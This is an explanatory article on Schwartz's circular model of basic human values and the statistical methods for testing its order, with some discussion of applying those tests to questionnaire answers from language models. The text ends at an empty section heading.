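# Schwartz's circle of basic human values, and whether language models reproduce its order

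## What are Schwartz's basic values, and why are they drawn as a circle?

The theory of basic human values is a social psychology theory that describes what people treat as important in life and how those priorities fit together. Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem developed it, and its founding text is *Universals in the content and structure of values* (Schwartz, 1992), a long chapter with data from 20 countries. In it, Schwartz asked what human values are about, whether one list can cover them, whether they mean the same to different groups, and how they relate to one another. He proposed ten broad values arranged in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting values opposite each other.

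If the circle is right, people who care more than most about one value should tend to care more than most about its neighbours and less than most about the values opposite it. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people's survey answers for three decades. More recently, researchers have looked for it in the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can fill in the same questionnaires.

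### The ten values

Schwartz defines a basic value as a goal that applies across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in the life of a person or group. Applying across situations distinguishes values from attitudes and norms. An attitude concerns a particular object, while a value such as obedience can matter to someone at work, at school, in sport and among friends. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz pointed out that many survey questions fail this condition. One popular scale classified people as materialists or post-materialists partly by whether they chose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. When other researchers replaced this option with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists rose or fell depending on whether unemployment or inflation was high at the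 time.

Schwartz derived his list from three requirements that every human group has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of the group. Conformity, for instance, comes from the second and third, since neither interaction nor group life runs smoothly unless people hold back impulses that might hurt others. Because the requirements are universal, he expected people in all cultures to recognise the values. In order around the circle they are:

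- **Self-direction:** independent thought and action; choosing, creating, exploring.
- **Stimulation:** excitement, novelty and challenge.
- **Hedonism:** pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself.
- **Achievement:** personal success by the standards of one's society.
- **Power:** status, and control over people and resources.
- **Security:** safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself.
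- **Conformity:** restraint of actions and impulses likely to upset others or violate social expectations.
- **Tradition:** respect for, and commitment to, the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion.
- **Benevolence:** the welfare of the people one deals with often.
- **Universalism:** understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature.

After universalism the order returns to self-direction.

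### Why a circle

Almost any action involves several values. In Schwartz's example, going to church may, for a given person, express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while working against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The four values expressed are next to each other in the list above, as are the three opposed. The remaining values, achievement, power and universalism, fall in the two gaps between those groups.

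A person can easily give weight to two goals if the same action usually advances both, but will be constantly frustrated if pursuing one tends to block the other. Schwartz claims that people meet these compatibilities and conflicts in everyday decisions, and that their priorities come to reflect them. He therefore places two values closer together on the circle the more compatible they are.

The values form a circle rather than a line because each shares some motive with the next, all the way round. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) spelled out many of these links in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. Self-direction is linked to stimulation because wanting to act autonomously goes with wanting exciting activity. Hedonism overlaps with both the search for new experience and the pursuit of one's own interests. Power and security both involve the wish to protect oneself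 from threats, and security, tradition and conformity all support a stable social order. Conformity is linked to benevolence because avoiding offence to others involves some thought for what they want. Benevolence and universalism differ mainly in whose welfare is at stake. The tolerance in universalism shares an intellectual openness with self-direction, which completes the circle.

Schwartz also groups the ten values into four higher-order values, which form two opposed pairs. *Openness to change* (self-direction and stimulation) involves readiness for new ideas and experiences, while *conservation* (security, conformity and tradition) involves order, self-restriction and resistance to change. In the other pair, *self-enhancement* (achievement and power) concerns one's own interests and *self-transcendence* (benevolence and universalism) concerns those of others. Hedonism belongs partly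 to openness and partly to self-enhancement, though it was closer to openness in about two thirds of the samples Schwartz had examined.

Two further contrasts each divide the circle in half. The first separates values that concern outcomes for oneself (openness and self-enhancement) from those that concern outcomes for other people or for institutions (conservation and self-transcendence). The second separates values that express growth (openness and self-transcendence) from those that express protection against anxiety and threat (self-enhancement and conservation). Schwartz added the second contrast after 1992, so it gives a reason for an order he had already proposed on other grounds.

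The circular distance between two values is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round the circle. With ten values, it runs from 1 for neighbours to 5 for opposites. Power and universalism are 5 steps apart, as are hedonism and tradition. Schwartz (2022) gave these two pairs as his examples of conflicts that people experience nearly everywhere.

Counting steps around the circle simplifies Schwartz's 1992 drawing, which put tradition and conformity in a single wedge, with tradition nearer the rim. The two share a broad goal, but tradition is more abstract and opposes openness more strongly. The list used for counting treats them as two successive positions. Schwartz and his co-authors also noted in 2012 that the distances between values may be unequal, so the value directly opposite another may not be the one it conflicts with most.

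The order also applies to how values relate to other traits and behaviours. If a trait or behaviour is most positively related to one value, its relation to the others should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) gave the example of religiosity, whose relation is most positive with tradition and declines on both sides towards hedonism.

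### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz wrote in 1992 that the values form a continuum of motivations and that his division of it into ten was arbitrary. Similarly, red shades into orange on a colour wheel, and how many colours to name depends on the purpose. Most later studies nevertheless treated the ten values as separate.

In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues divided the continuum into narrower values. They looked for definitions with more than one component, then checked whether the components had behaved differently in earlier data. Security, for example, had been measured with a single score that combined concern for the stability of society with concern for personal safety. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the stability of society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, but concern for personal safety did not predict this expectation.

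Six of the ten values split in this way:

| Original value | Narrower values |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | thought; action |
| Power | dominance (over people); resources |
| Security | personal; societal |
| Conformity | rules; interpersonal (not upsetting others) |
| Benevolence | caring; dependability |
| Universalism | concern (for justice and equality); nature; tolerance |

Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and a narrower form of tradition each remained a single value. Two new values brought the total to nineteen. *Face*, the wish to keep up one's public image and avoid humiliation, lies between power and security, and *humility* lies between conformity and benevolence.

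The nineteen-value circle differs from the ten-value list in one part of the order. It places tradition between societal security and conformity to rules, whereas the ten-value list places it between conformity and benevolence. The expected neighbours in the conservation region therefore differ slightly between a test with nineteen values and a test with ten. Elsewhere, the nineteen values can be combined into the ten, or into the four higher-order values, without changing the order.

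### The questionnaires

Schwartz developed four main questionnaires for adults. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists abstract terms with short explanations, such as "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate the rest against those, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). People with little schooling found this hard. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) replaced the abstract terms with short descriptions of a person, and respondents judge how much that person is like them. It has a 40-item version, a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, and a revised version, the PVQ-RR, which measures all nineteen values with three portraits each.

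| Questionnaire | Items | What respondents rate | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 (56 in the first version) | importance of abstract terms | .61 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | likeness to a person, in two sentences | .64 |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | likeness to a person, in two sentences | .57 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | likeness to a person, in one sentence | .77 for ten values, .72 for nineteen |

The reliability figures, from Schwartz's 2021 comparison, are Cronbach's alphas, which rise towards 1 as answers to the items for the same value agree more closely. The older instruments score low partly because Schwartz chose varied items to cover the breadth of each value, and answers to varied items agree less. The PVQ-21 also has only two items for most values and three for universalism. Low reliability affects any test of the circle, because noise in the scores weakens the correlations between them.

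One PVQ-RR portrait for universalism–nature is "It is important to her to care for nature", with the pronoun matched to the respondent. Respondents answer on a scale from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". (Schwartz's 2021 table prints the bottom of the scale as 0, but the 2012 paper numbers its six answers from 1, as does *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, a later study that used the PVQ-RR.) Someone who answers 5, 4 and 6 to the three nature portraits scores 5, the average. Because a respondent can give high marks to every portrait, researchers usually then subtract each person's overall average from their scores, which is called centring.

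The SVS assumes that people have put their values into words and can report them, while the portraits assume only that people can recognise their own values in a description of somebody else. Even this weaker assumption may not be true of a language model. Its score records how it completed the form, but cannot establish whether it holds the value, in the sense of a goal that guides what it does.

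### Value ranking and value structure

Researchers produce a *value ranking* by averaging each value's questionnaire scores across all respondents and sorting the averages. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, reported considerable agreement between societies on which values matter more than others.

The *value structure* is the pattern of correlations between values across respondents. If people who score higher than others on stimulation also tend to score higher than others on hedonism, the correlation between the two values is positive, up to a maximum of 1. If they tend to score lower on hedonism, it is negative, down to −1. If knowing one score doesn't help in guessing the other, it is near zero. Correlations don't depend on the average level of either value. If every respondent rated power two points higher, power would rank higher, but its correlations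 with other values would stay the same.

An invented example with two pairs of people shows how the two results come apart.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Universalism | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Achievement | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Power | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All four people rank the values identically, and Anna and Ben have the same average score on each value as Carla and David (5.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5). But Anna scores higher than Ben on benevolence and universalism and lower on achievement and power, so neighbouring values rise together and opposed values fall as they rise, as the circle requires. Carla scores a point higher than David on everything, so benevolence rises with power, even though the two are opposed. She may care more about all four values, or she may just prefer higher numbers. Two people are far too few for a real test, since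 the correlation between any two values can then only be 1 or −1.

A respondent can match the usual human ranking, with benevolence high and power low, without giving any evidence about the circular structure, because a single completed questionnaire contains a ranking but no correlations. This is a practical difficulty with language models, since a model that returns the same answers every time counts as one respondent, however often a researcher repeats the questions. Correlations between values can be calculated only when something makes the answers differ, such as a changed prompt, a different assigned role, another model, or a new text to score.

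## What does the circle predict about correlations between values?

To test the circle on survey answers, a researcher needs a distance for each pair of values and an expected correlation for each distance. The distance is the number of steps between the two values around the circle. A small statistical model gives the expected correlations and also shows why opposed values can have a correlation near zero even when the circle is right.

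### Counting the steps

Number the ten values in the order of the earlier list, from self-direction (1) to universalism (10). For two values with numbers i and j on a circle of n values, the circular distance is

min(|i − j|, n − |i − j|)

The first term is the number of steps in one direction, and the second is the number in the other. Stimulation is number 2 and benevolence is number 9, so they are 7 steps apart in one direction and 3 in the other. Their distance is the smaller number, 3.

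Ten values make 45 pairs. There are ten pairs at each distance from 1 to 4 but only five at distance 5, because each value has two others at every shorter distance and only one opposite. The average correlation for opposites therefore uses half as many pairs as the other averages. Nineteen values make 171 pairs, 19 at each distance from 1 to 9, and no value has an exact opposite. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the nineteen-value circle to detect values in texts, expresses distance as a share of half the circle, so its largest distance is 18/19, or about 0.95.

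The count also depends on how the researcher places tradition and conformity, which Schwartz drew in a single wedge. If they share one angle, the circle has nine positions instead of ten.

| Circular distance | Pairs with ten positions | Pairs with nine positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 5 | none |

Coding the circle with nine positions fits Schwartz's account of which values are neighbours better than coding it with ten. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, listed twelve adjacent pairs and the motive that each pair shares. These are exactly the twelve pairs at distance 0 or 1 in the right-hand column. Coding with ten positions moves two of them, conformity with benevolence and tradition with security, to distance 2. Most of the other distances stay the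 same or change by one step, so the number of positions matters more for individual pairs in the conservation region than for the overall trend.

### From distance to correlation

Schwartz's argument about compatible goals says which correlations should be higher than others, but it doesn't say how high. A simple model supplies numbers. Give each value an angle θ on the circle, with 36° between neighbours, and suppose that a person's score on value i is

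score = g + a(X cos θᵢ + Y sin θᵢ) + noise

Here g is the person's general rating level, the tendency to give high or low marks to everything. X and Y are the person's leanings along two perpendicular directions, and a sets how strongly these leanings affect the scores. Each value has its own noise.

If self-direction is at 0°, then for someone with X = 1 and Y = 0, the circular part of the model raises the self-direction score by a and the scores of its neighbours, stimulation and universalism, by 0.81a. Hedonism and benevolence rise by 0.31a. Achievement and tradition fall by 0.31a, power and conformity fall by 0.81a, and security, directly opposite self-direction, falls by a.

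Now take many people, and assume that X and Y are uncorrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that neither is related to g. The covariance of two scores measures how far they vary together, before division by their spreads turns it into a correlation. For values i and j it is

var(g) + a²(cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ) = var(g) + a² cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The covariance depends only on the difference between the two values' angles. The cosine of that difference is 1 at 0°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°, so the covariance falls steadily as two values move apart on the circle. Because every score has the same variance in this model, the correlations fall in the same way.

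The assumption that X and Y have equal variance is a strong one. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, fitted almost this model to 98 national samples from the European Social Survey, but let the two variances differ. Their two directions each divide the circle in half, one contrasting personal with social values and the other growth with protection. The general rating level accounted for 12% to 32% of the variance in answers, the personal–social direction for 10% to 29%, and the growth–protection direction for 2% to 22%. Turkey in 2008 had the least favourable figure in each range (32%, 10% and 2%).

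When one direction is much weaker than the other, the circle flattens into an ellipse, and pairs of values that are equally far apart on the circle no longer have the same correlation. If only the personal–social contrast remains, hedonism and stimulation are still positively correlated, since both are well inside the personal half. Self-direction and universalism are also neighbours, but the dividing line runs between them, so the model (leaving g aside) now predicts a slightly negative correlation.

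### Why opposed values need not be negatively correlated

The table uses the equal-variance model with the circular variance (a²) and the noise variance both set to 0.5. It gives the correlations without a general rating level, with a general rating level of variance 0.5, and after centring.

| Circular distance | Angle | No general level | With general level | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
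| 1 | 36° | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 108° | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.40 | 0.06 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 180° | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Without the general level g, neighbouring values have a covariance of 0.5 × cos 36°, or 0.40. Each score has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the correlation is also 0.40. Including g adds 0.5 to both the covariance and the variance, which raises the correlation to 0.90/1.5, or 0.60. For opposite values, the added 0.5 cancels the −0.5 covariance from the circle, so the correlation is 0. The correlations keep the same order, but none of them is negative.

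Noise, by contrast, increases the variances without changing the covariances between values, so every correlation moves towards zero but keeps its sign.

The correlations in the middle column are close to those in large surveys. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) examined uncentred scores from six samples. In the largest, with 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.27. In the invented example, they range from 0.00 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.30. The share of positive correlations ranged from 76% to 100% across the six samples.

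Opposed values may be close to unrelated even where the circle fits well. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, sorted 318 tables of value correlations into eight groups and estimated the correlation between opposite points on the circle for each group, after allowing for noise. This correlation was between −0.20 and 0.04 in the three groups that matched the theory best. Across all eight groups, it ranged from −1.00, which the model gives when there is no general level, to 0.62. Steinmetz and colleagues suspected that response styles, such as agreeing with items regardless of their content, had raised all the correlations in the group with 0.62.

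### What centring does

The general level g adds the same amount to every score, so subtracting each person's average removes it completely. With equally spaced values the ten cosines sum to zero, as do the ten sines, so the average contains none of the circular part. It does contain a little noise, the mean of the ten noise terms. This is why the last column of the table differs slightly from the first instead of matching it. (If the values are unevenly spaced, the average usually picks up some of the circular part as well, and centring removes that too.)

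Centring also forces some correlations to be negative. After it, each person's scores sum to zero. The sum is then the same for everyone, so its variance is zero. But the variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariances of all the pairs. If there are n values, each with variance v, and their average correlation is r̄, then

0 = nv + n(n − 1)v r̄

and therefore r̄ = −1/(n − 1). For ten values, the average correlation must be −0.11, and for nineteen it must be −0.06. If a researcher centres only the four higher-order scores on their own average, it must be −0.33. The constraint is exact when every value has equal weight in the average, as in the nineteen-value PVQ-RR. It is approximate for the PVQ-21, where universalism has an extra item.

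Centring can create negative correlations even when the values don't form a circle. If ten scores consisted only of a general level and noise, centring would make the correlation −0.11 at every distance. A correlation of −0.10 between centred scores for power and universalism is therefore about what random answers would produce. It is more useful to compare correlations at different distances, because in this model centring can't create a decline from near pairs to far ones.

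The problem is worse with groups of values. If ten centred scores are split into any two sets of five, the average of one set is exactly the negative of the average of the other, so the two averages have a correlation of −1 whatever people answered. Strack and Dobewall raised a related objection to two earlier studies, which had measured the conflict between growth and protection by correlating averages of centred items. Some negative correlation was expected as an artefact, so finding one could not show whether the conflict existed in a given country.

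There are still good reasons to centre. Schwartz has argued that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and therefore on how important a value is to someone relative to their other values. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, also recommends centred scores for comparing priorities and for correlating values with other variables.

Borg and Bardi objected to routine centring because a high average rating may partly reflect how much values in general guide a person, and not just a liking for high numbers. In the European sample, people's average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, about as strongly as self-direction did (0.23) and more strongly than any of the other nine values. Centring discards that information. It also changes what a correlation means, since a high centred score on tradition implies lower scores elsewhere.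 Borg and Bardi left open whether researchers should centre, though they leaned towards using the raw ratings. Reporting both sets of correlations seems safest for testing the circle, because differences in people's average ratings hide negative correlations in the raw data, while centring forces some correlations to be negative.

### How strong is the claim?

"The values form a circle" can mean several things, some much easier to satisfy than others. From weakest to strongest:

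| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Opposed poles | Values from opposed higher-order groups correlate less than values from the same group. |
| Correct order | The values follow the predicted sequence around a circle, at any spacing, and correlations fall as the angle between two values grows. |
| Monotonic decline by steps | Every pair at one distance correlates more highly than every pair one step further apart. |
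| Equal spacing | All pairs at the same distance have the same correlation. |
| Exact cosine | These correlations equal a constant plus a multiple of the cosine of the angle. |

Louis Guttman introduced the term circumplex in 1954 for a table of correlations that fall with distance from the diagonal and then rise again. TIBCO's *Example 8*, a page in a statistics software guide, illustrates it with six abilities measured in 710 Chicago schoolchildren. Guttman distinguished the circulant, in which the variables are equally spaced around the circle, from the quasi-circumplex, which keeps their order but allows uneven spacing. In both, variables on opposite sides of the circle may have a negative, zero or positive correlation.

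Schwartz's theory needs only the quasi-circumplex. He told Steinmetz and colleagues that it specifies only a circular order, so the values need not be equally spaced or equally far from the centre. A value nearer the centre has a smaller circular part in its score and correlates more weakly with its neighbours. Acton and Revelle, writing about circles of interpersonal traits, treated equal spacing and constant radius as separate properties, each with its own test. They added a third property, the absence of a preferred rotation, which means that the variables spread around the circle instead of bunching at the ends of two axes.

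Statistical tests on people disagree about even the weaker version, the quasi-circumplex. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, found support for a modified quasi-circumplex but not the simple circumplex in 10,857 people from 27 countries. *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (2007) found little support for a quasi-circumplex among French and Swiss respondents, mainly because some values were too highly correlated to tell apart.

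Researchers used to judge a circumplex by looking over the correlations for a cosine pattern, according to *On the relationship between circumplexes* (Yik and Russell, 2004). *Circumplex models for correlation matrices* (Browne, 1992) gave them a way to estimate the angles instead of assuming them. An earlier model by T. W. Anderson could handle only positive correlations, and Browne replaced its formula with one that also allows negative ones. In Browne's formula, the noise-free correlation between two variables is a constant plus multiples of the cosine of the angle between them, of twice that angle, and so on. The worked example with a general level is the simplest case, 0.5 + 0.5 cos θ, which is 1 at 0° and 0 at 180°. Adding further terms changes how the correlation falls as the angle grows, for instance steeply at first and then slowly.

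A common shortcut is to average the correlations at each distance and check that the averages fall as distance increases. In *Investigating the Circumplex Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)*, Hinz, Brähler and colleagues (2005) did a related check on data from 1,896 people in Germany by computing the rank correlation between the theoretical distances and the observed correlations. Much weaker structures than the circle also produce falling averages. The next table compares the worked example, without a general level, with two alternatives. In the first, security and conformity have swapped places. In the second, which has no circle, the five values from self-direction to power correlate at 0.50 with one another, as do the five from security to universalism, and every correlation between the two blocks is −0.50.

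| Average correlation at distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted circle | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Security and conformity swapped | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.37 | −0.46 |
| Two blocks, no circle | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 |

The average correlation falls at every step in all three rows. It falls in the two-block structure because neighbours usually belong to the same block, while values further apart are more likely to belong to different ones. Individual pairs distinguish the structures much better than averages do. Power and security are neighbours, as are universalism and self-direction, so the circle predicts a correlation of 0.40 for both pairs, but the two-block structure predicts −0.50. A study that reports only the falling averages has shown some opposition between the two sides of the circle, but may not have shown the order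 within each side.

### The wave around the circle

The same model predicts how values relate to something outside the questionnaire, such as religiosity, health or voting. Call the outside variable Z and suppose that the noise in the value scores is unrelated to it. The covariance of value i with Z is then

cov(g, Z) + a[cos θᵢ cov(X, Z) + sin θᵢ cov(Y, Z)]

A cosine and a sine of the same angle always combine into a single shifted cosine, so this equals

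cov(g, Z) + aR cos(θᵢ − φ)

where R measures how strongly Z is related to the two leanings together, and φ is the direction on the circle in which that relation is most positive. Plotted in circular order, the ten correlations with Z trace one complete wave, with its peak at φ and its trough directly opposite. The peak can fall between two values. If Z is related to the general rating level, the whole wave moves up or down. If Z is unrelated to X and Y, the wave is flat. Z can be anything that varies across respondents, including an instruction to a language model to answer as someone who holds a stated value.

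The European figures in Borg and Bardi provide a check on Schwartz's own example, religiosity. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, starting with tradition.

| Value | Correlation with religiosity, uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Conformity | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Security | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Power | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Achievement | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Hedonism | −0.10 | −0.18 |
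| Stimulation | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Self-direction | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Universalism | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In both columns, the correlations never rise going from tradition to hedonism in either direction around the circle. Centring lowers them by 0.03 to 0.10 but barely changes their pattern.

The centred figures don't quite follow a cosine, though. With the values 36° apart, the best-fitting cosine accounts for about 82% of the variation among them. It peaks between conformity and tradition, and predicts 0.17 for tradition and 0.10 for benevolence, while the observed figures are 0.30 and 0.02. Tradition is probably higher than its position on the circle predicts partly because its definition refers to religious customs, a link to religiosity that its neighbours don't share. In the model, this link would break the assumption that the noise is unrelated to Z.

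Schwartz reads departures from the wave as a sign that several motives influence the behaviour. Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models of psychological constructs*, built an index of how closely a set of correlations follows a sine wave, which has the same shape as a cosine. When they applied it to the European Social Survey, the fit was adequate to very good for two thirds of the variables.

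## How is circular order tested on questionnaire data?

To test the circle, a researcher uses a set of answers to calculate the correlation between each pair of values, then compares the correlations with the predicted order. Before calculating any statistics, the researcher makes several choices that affect how the result can be interpreted.

### From answers to correlations

The researcher first chooses whether to compare people, as in a survey, or prompts, models or texts, as in a study of language models. The correlations between values describe only how those cases vary, so a result across models can't be assumed to hold across runs of one model. Runs of the same prompt also resemble one another, so running each of ten prompts fifty times gives a sample closer to ten respondents than to 500.

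Researchers then score each value, usually by averaging its items. Noise in these scores can change the order of the correlations, because it weakens some more than others. The observed correlation between two scores is roughly their true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose two neighbouring values have a true correlation of 0.50 and reliabilities of 0.50. Their observed correlation is 0.25. Two values that are two steps apart, with a true correlation of 0.35 and reliabilities of 0.80, have an observed correlation of 0.28. The neighbouring values now appear less correlated than the more distant pair, even though the true correlations follow the order the theory predicts.

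The researcher then decides whether to centre the scores. Centring lowers most correlations, for the reasons given in the previous section. Next, the researcher computes the correlation matrix, which every test below uses as its starting point.

### Counting predictions on a six-value circle

If six values, A to F, are placed in alphabetical order around a circle, they form 15 pairs: six are one step apart, six are two steps apart and three are three steps apart. The circle predicts that the values in any closer pair correlate more highly than those in any more distant pair. This gives 72 predictions: 6 × 6 = 36 comparing pairs one and two steps apart, 6 × 3 = 18 comparing pairs one and three steps apart, and 6 × 3 = 18 comparing pairs two and three steps apart.

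Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie published a test based on such predictions in 1987. *RANDALL a Microsoft FORTRAN program for a randomization test* put it into practice for circular models of colour perception, vocational interests and interpersonal behaviour, and *RTHORR* (2023) is a package that runs it in the statistical language R. The correspondence index is

(predictions met − predictions violated) / all predictions

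The index runs from −1 to 1, and a tied prediction counts as neither met nor violated. If the true correlations are 0.4, 0 and −0.4 at distances 1, 2 and 3, all 72 predictions hold and the index is 1.

Now suppose that A and B swap places in the data but keep their original order in the theory. A then correlates with C at 0.4 instead of 0, and B with C at 0 instead of 0.4. Of the 72 predictions, 42 hold, 8 fail and 22 are ties, so the index is (42 − 8)/72, or 0.47.

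To judge an index, Hubert and Arabie's method compares it with the results for shuffled value names. There are 720 ways to assign six names to six positions, but rotating or reflecting a circle leaves all its distances unchanged, so every circular order appears 12 times. That leaves 60 distinct orders. With the same correlations of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, they score as follows:

| Correspondence index | Number of orders |
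|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.47 | 6 |
| 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.03 to 0.08 | 33 |
| −0.38 to −0.47 | 17 |

The average over the 60 orders is exactly 0. The p-value is the share of orders that fit at least as well as the predicted one. A correct prediction gives a p-value of 1/60, or 0.017, the lowest possible with six values. If the prediction swaps two neighbouring values, seven orders fit at least as well, so the p-value is 7/60, or 0.12, which fails the usual 0.05 threshold even on noise-free data.

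In the R version, the `randall` function tests every relabelling when there are up to eight variables and a random 50,000 when there are more. It calculates the p-value from the number of predictions met, so a tie counts against the hypothesis there but not in the index.

Most published uses of the test concern John Holland's six types of vocational interest, which form a hexagon in the order realistic, investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional. The Myers-Briggs Company's *Appendix 3* gives the correlations between them for 2,900 people in Australia. Neighbouring types correlate at 0.42 to 0.53, types two steps apart at 0.26 to 0.40, and opposite types at 0.12 to 0.14. So all 72 predictions hold and the index is 1, even though every correlation is positive. The printed p is 0.02, which is the lowest possible value with six variables, however many people respond.

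*Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to ratings made by language models. Three models rated 1,636 Chinese occupations on Holland's six types, and one of them, acting separately as arbitrator, settled large disagreements. The average correlation fell with distance around the circle, as Holland's order predicts, from 0.09 for neighbours to −0.08 for types two steps apart and −0.33 for opposites. A map of the types also looked broadly circular. But the index was 0.653, with p = 0.136, so about eight of the 60 possible orders fitted at least as well as Holland's.

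Han and colleagues attribute the low index to a weakened gradient. That explanation is doubtful because the index depends only on the order of the correlations, so shrinking them all by the same proportion leaves it unchanged. A lower index must come from particular pairs being out of order, which can't be seen in the three averages.

### Why ordinary p-values overstate the evidence

A simpler statistic is the rank correlation between the pairs' circular distances and their observed correlations. Hinz and colleagues calculated it alongside their maps and factor analyses. A value of −1 means that the observed correlations always fall as distance increases. In the six-value example with two neighbours exchanged, the value is −0.54.

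For the rank correlation of −0.54, counting the orders that do at least as well again gives a p-value of 7/60, or 0.12. The usual formula for 15 observations gives about 0.02 in a one-sided test, which is about six times too small. It assumes that the observations are independent, but the 15 correlations come from only six sets of scores.

The 45 correlations between ten values are not independent, because each value appears in nine of them. If the tradition items are noisy, all nine correlations with tradition move towards zero. The correlations also restrict one another. If benevolence correlates at 0.9 with universalism, and universalism at 0.9 with self-direction, then benevolence and self-direction must correlate at 0.62 or higher. The predictions about which correlations are larger are even less independent, since there are 800 of them from the same 45 correlations, so a binomial test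 on the number of predictions met would be unsuitable.

A label permutation test avoids the problem by shuffling whole values instead of single correlations. When "tradition" swaps names with "power", its nine correlations move together, along with any noise they share. The shuffled tables therefore have the same dependence among correlations as the real one and differ only in which name is attached to which position. The same test works for any measure that depends on the names, including the rank correlation. Ten values have 181,440 distinct circular orders, so the smallest possible p-value is far lower than with six.

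A small p-value doesn't show that the whole order is right. Suppose each distance around the circle of ten values has its own correlation, but the predicted order swaps two neighbouring values. Of the 800 predictions, 678 hold, 16 fail and 106 are ties. The index is still 0.83, and p is well below 0.001.

The two-block structure from the previous section is more troubling. It divides the circle into two halves with no order within either, but 360 of the circle's predictions are still met, 60 are violated and 380 are tied, for an index of 0.38. Of the 126 ways to split ten names into two blocks of five, only the five that cut the circle in half score this high, so the p-value is 5/126, or 0.04. Many researchers would call that significant support for the circle.

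One remedy is to shuffle the value names only within the higher-order groups. With hedonism fixed, there are 2 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 48 such orders, so the smallest possible p is about 0.02. In the two-block data, all 48 fit equally well, so p is 1, as it should be when the data contain no evidence about the finer order.

Shuffling names also treats the correlation matrix as fixed, however few respondents produced it. To see how much the result depends on the particular sample, the researcher can resample the respondents with replacement and repeat the analysis on each new sample. For a language model, the researcher would resample the prompts, models or texts that vary, instead of the individual runs.

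### Maps: scaling and stress

Most evidence for Schwartz's circle has come from maps of the correlations between values. *The structural organization of human values* (Bilsky and Janik) describes ordinal multidimensional scaling (MDS) as a central approach for analysing value structure. The method places the values on a flat map so that more highly correlated values lie closer together, using only the rank order of the correlations. The analyst then checks whether the map divides into regions in the sequence the theory predicts.

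The usual measure of misfit is Stress-1,

√[ Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² ]

where the sums run over all pairs, d is the distance between two points on the map, and d̂ is the nearest set of distances that follows the order of the correlations exactly. Zero is a perfect fit.

Stress measures how well a flat map represents the correlations. It can't test the predicted order, because its formula doesn't use the value names. In the six-value example, the correct order gives a regular hexagon with zero stress. Exchanging A and B gives the same hexagon with those two labels swapped, and the stress is still zero. Researchers often add a permutation test of the stress, which compares the real data with scrambled data. A small p is evidence that the map reflects more than noise, but it doesn't support one circular order over another.

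Stress can even be zero when there is no circle. With the two-block data, ordinal MDS can collapse the ten values into two points, one for each block. Distances within a block are then all zero and distances between blocks are all equal, which satisfies the order of the correlations perfectly. Stress also tends to rise with the number of points, so a stress level that would be poor for six values may be good for 57 items.

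The researcher also chooses a starting map. MDS programs move the points step by step from this map to reduce the stress, and they can get stuck at a map that is better than similar maps but not the best available. If the theory is true, starting from Schwartz's circle makes the program less likely to stop at a poor map. But if the data only weakly constrain where some values belong, their points may stay near their starting positions, and the final map then shows an order that the researcher put in. It is safest to run the analysis from the theoretical circle and from many random arrangements. If the random starts reach equally low stress with a different order, the data don't determine the order.

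### Comparing a map with a reference

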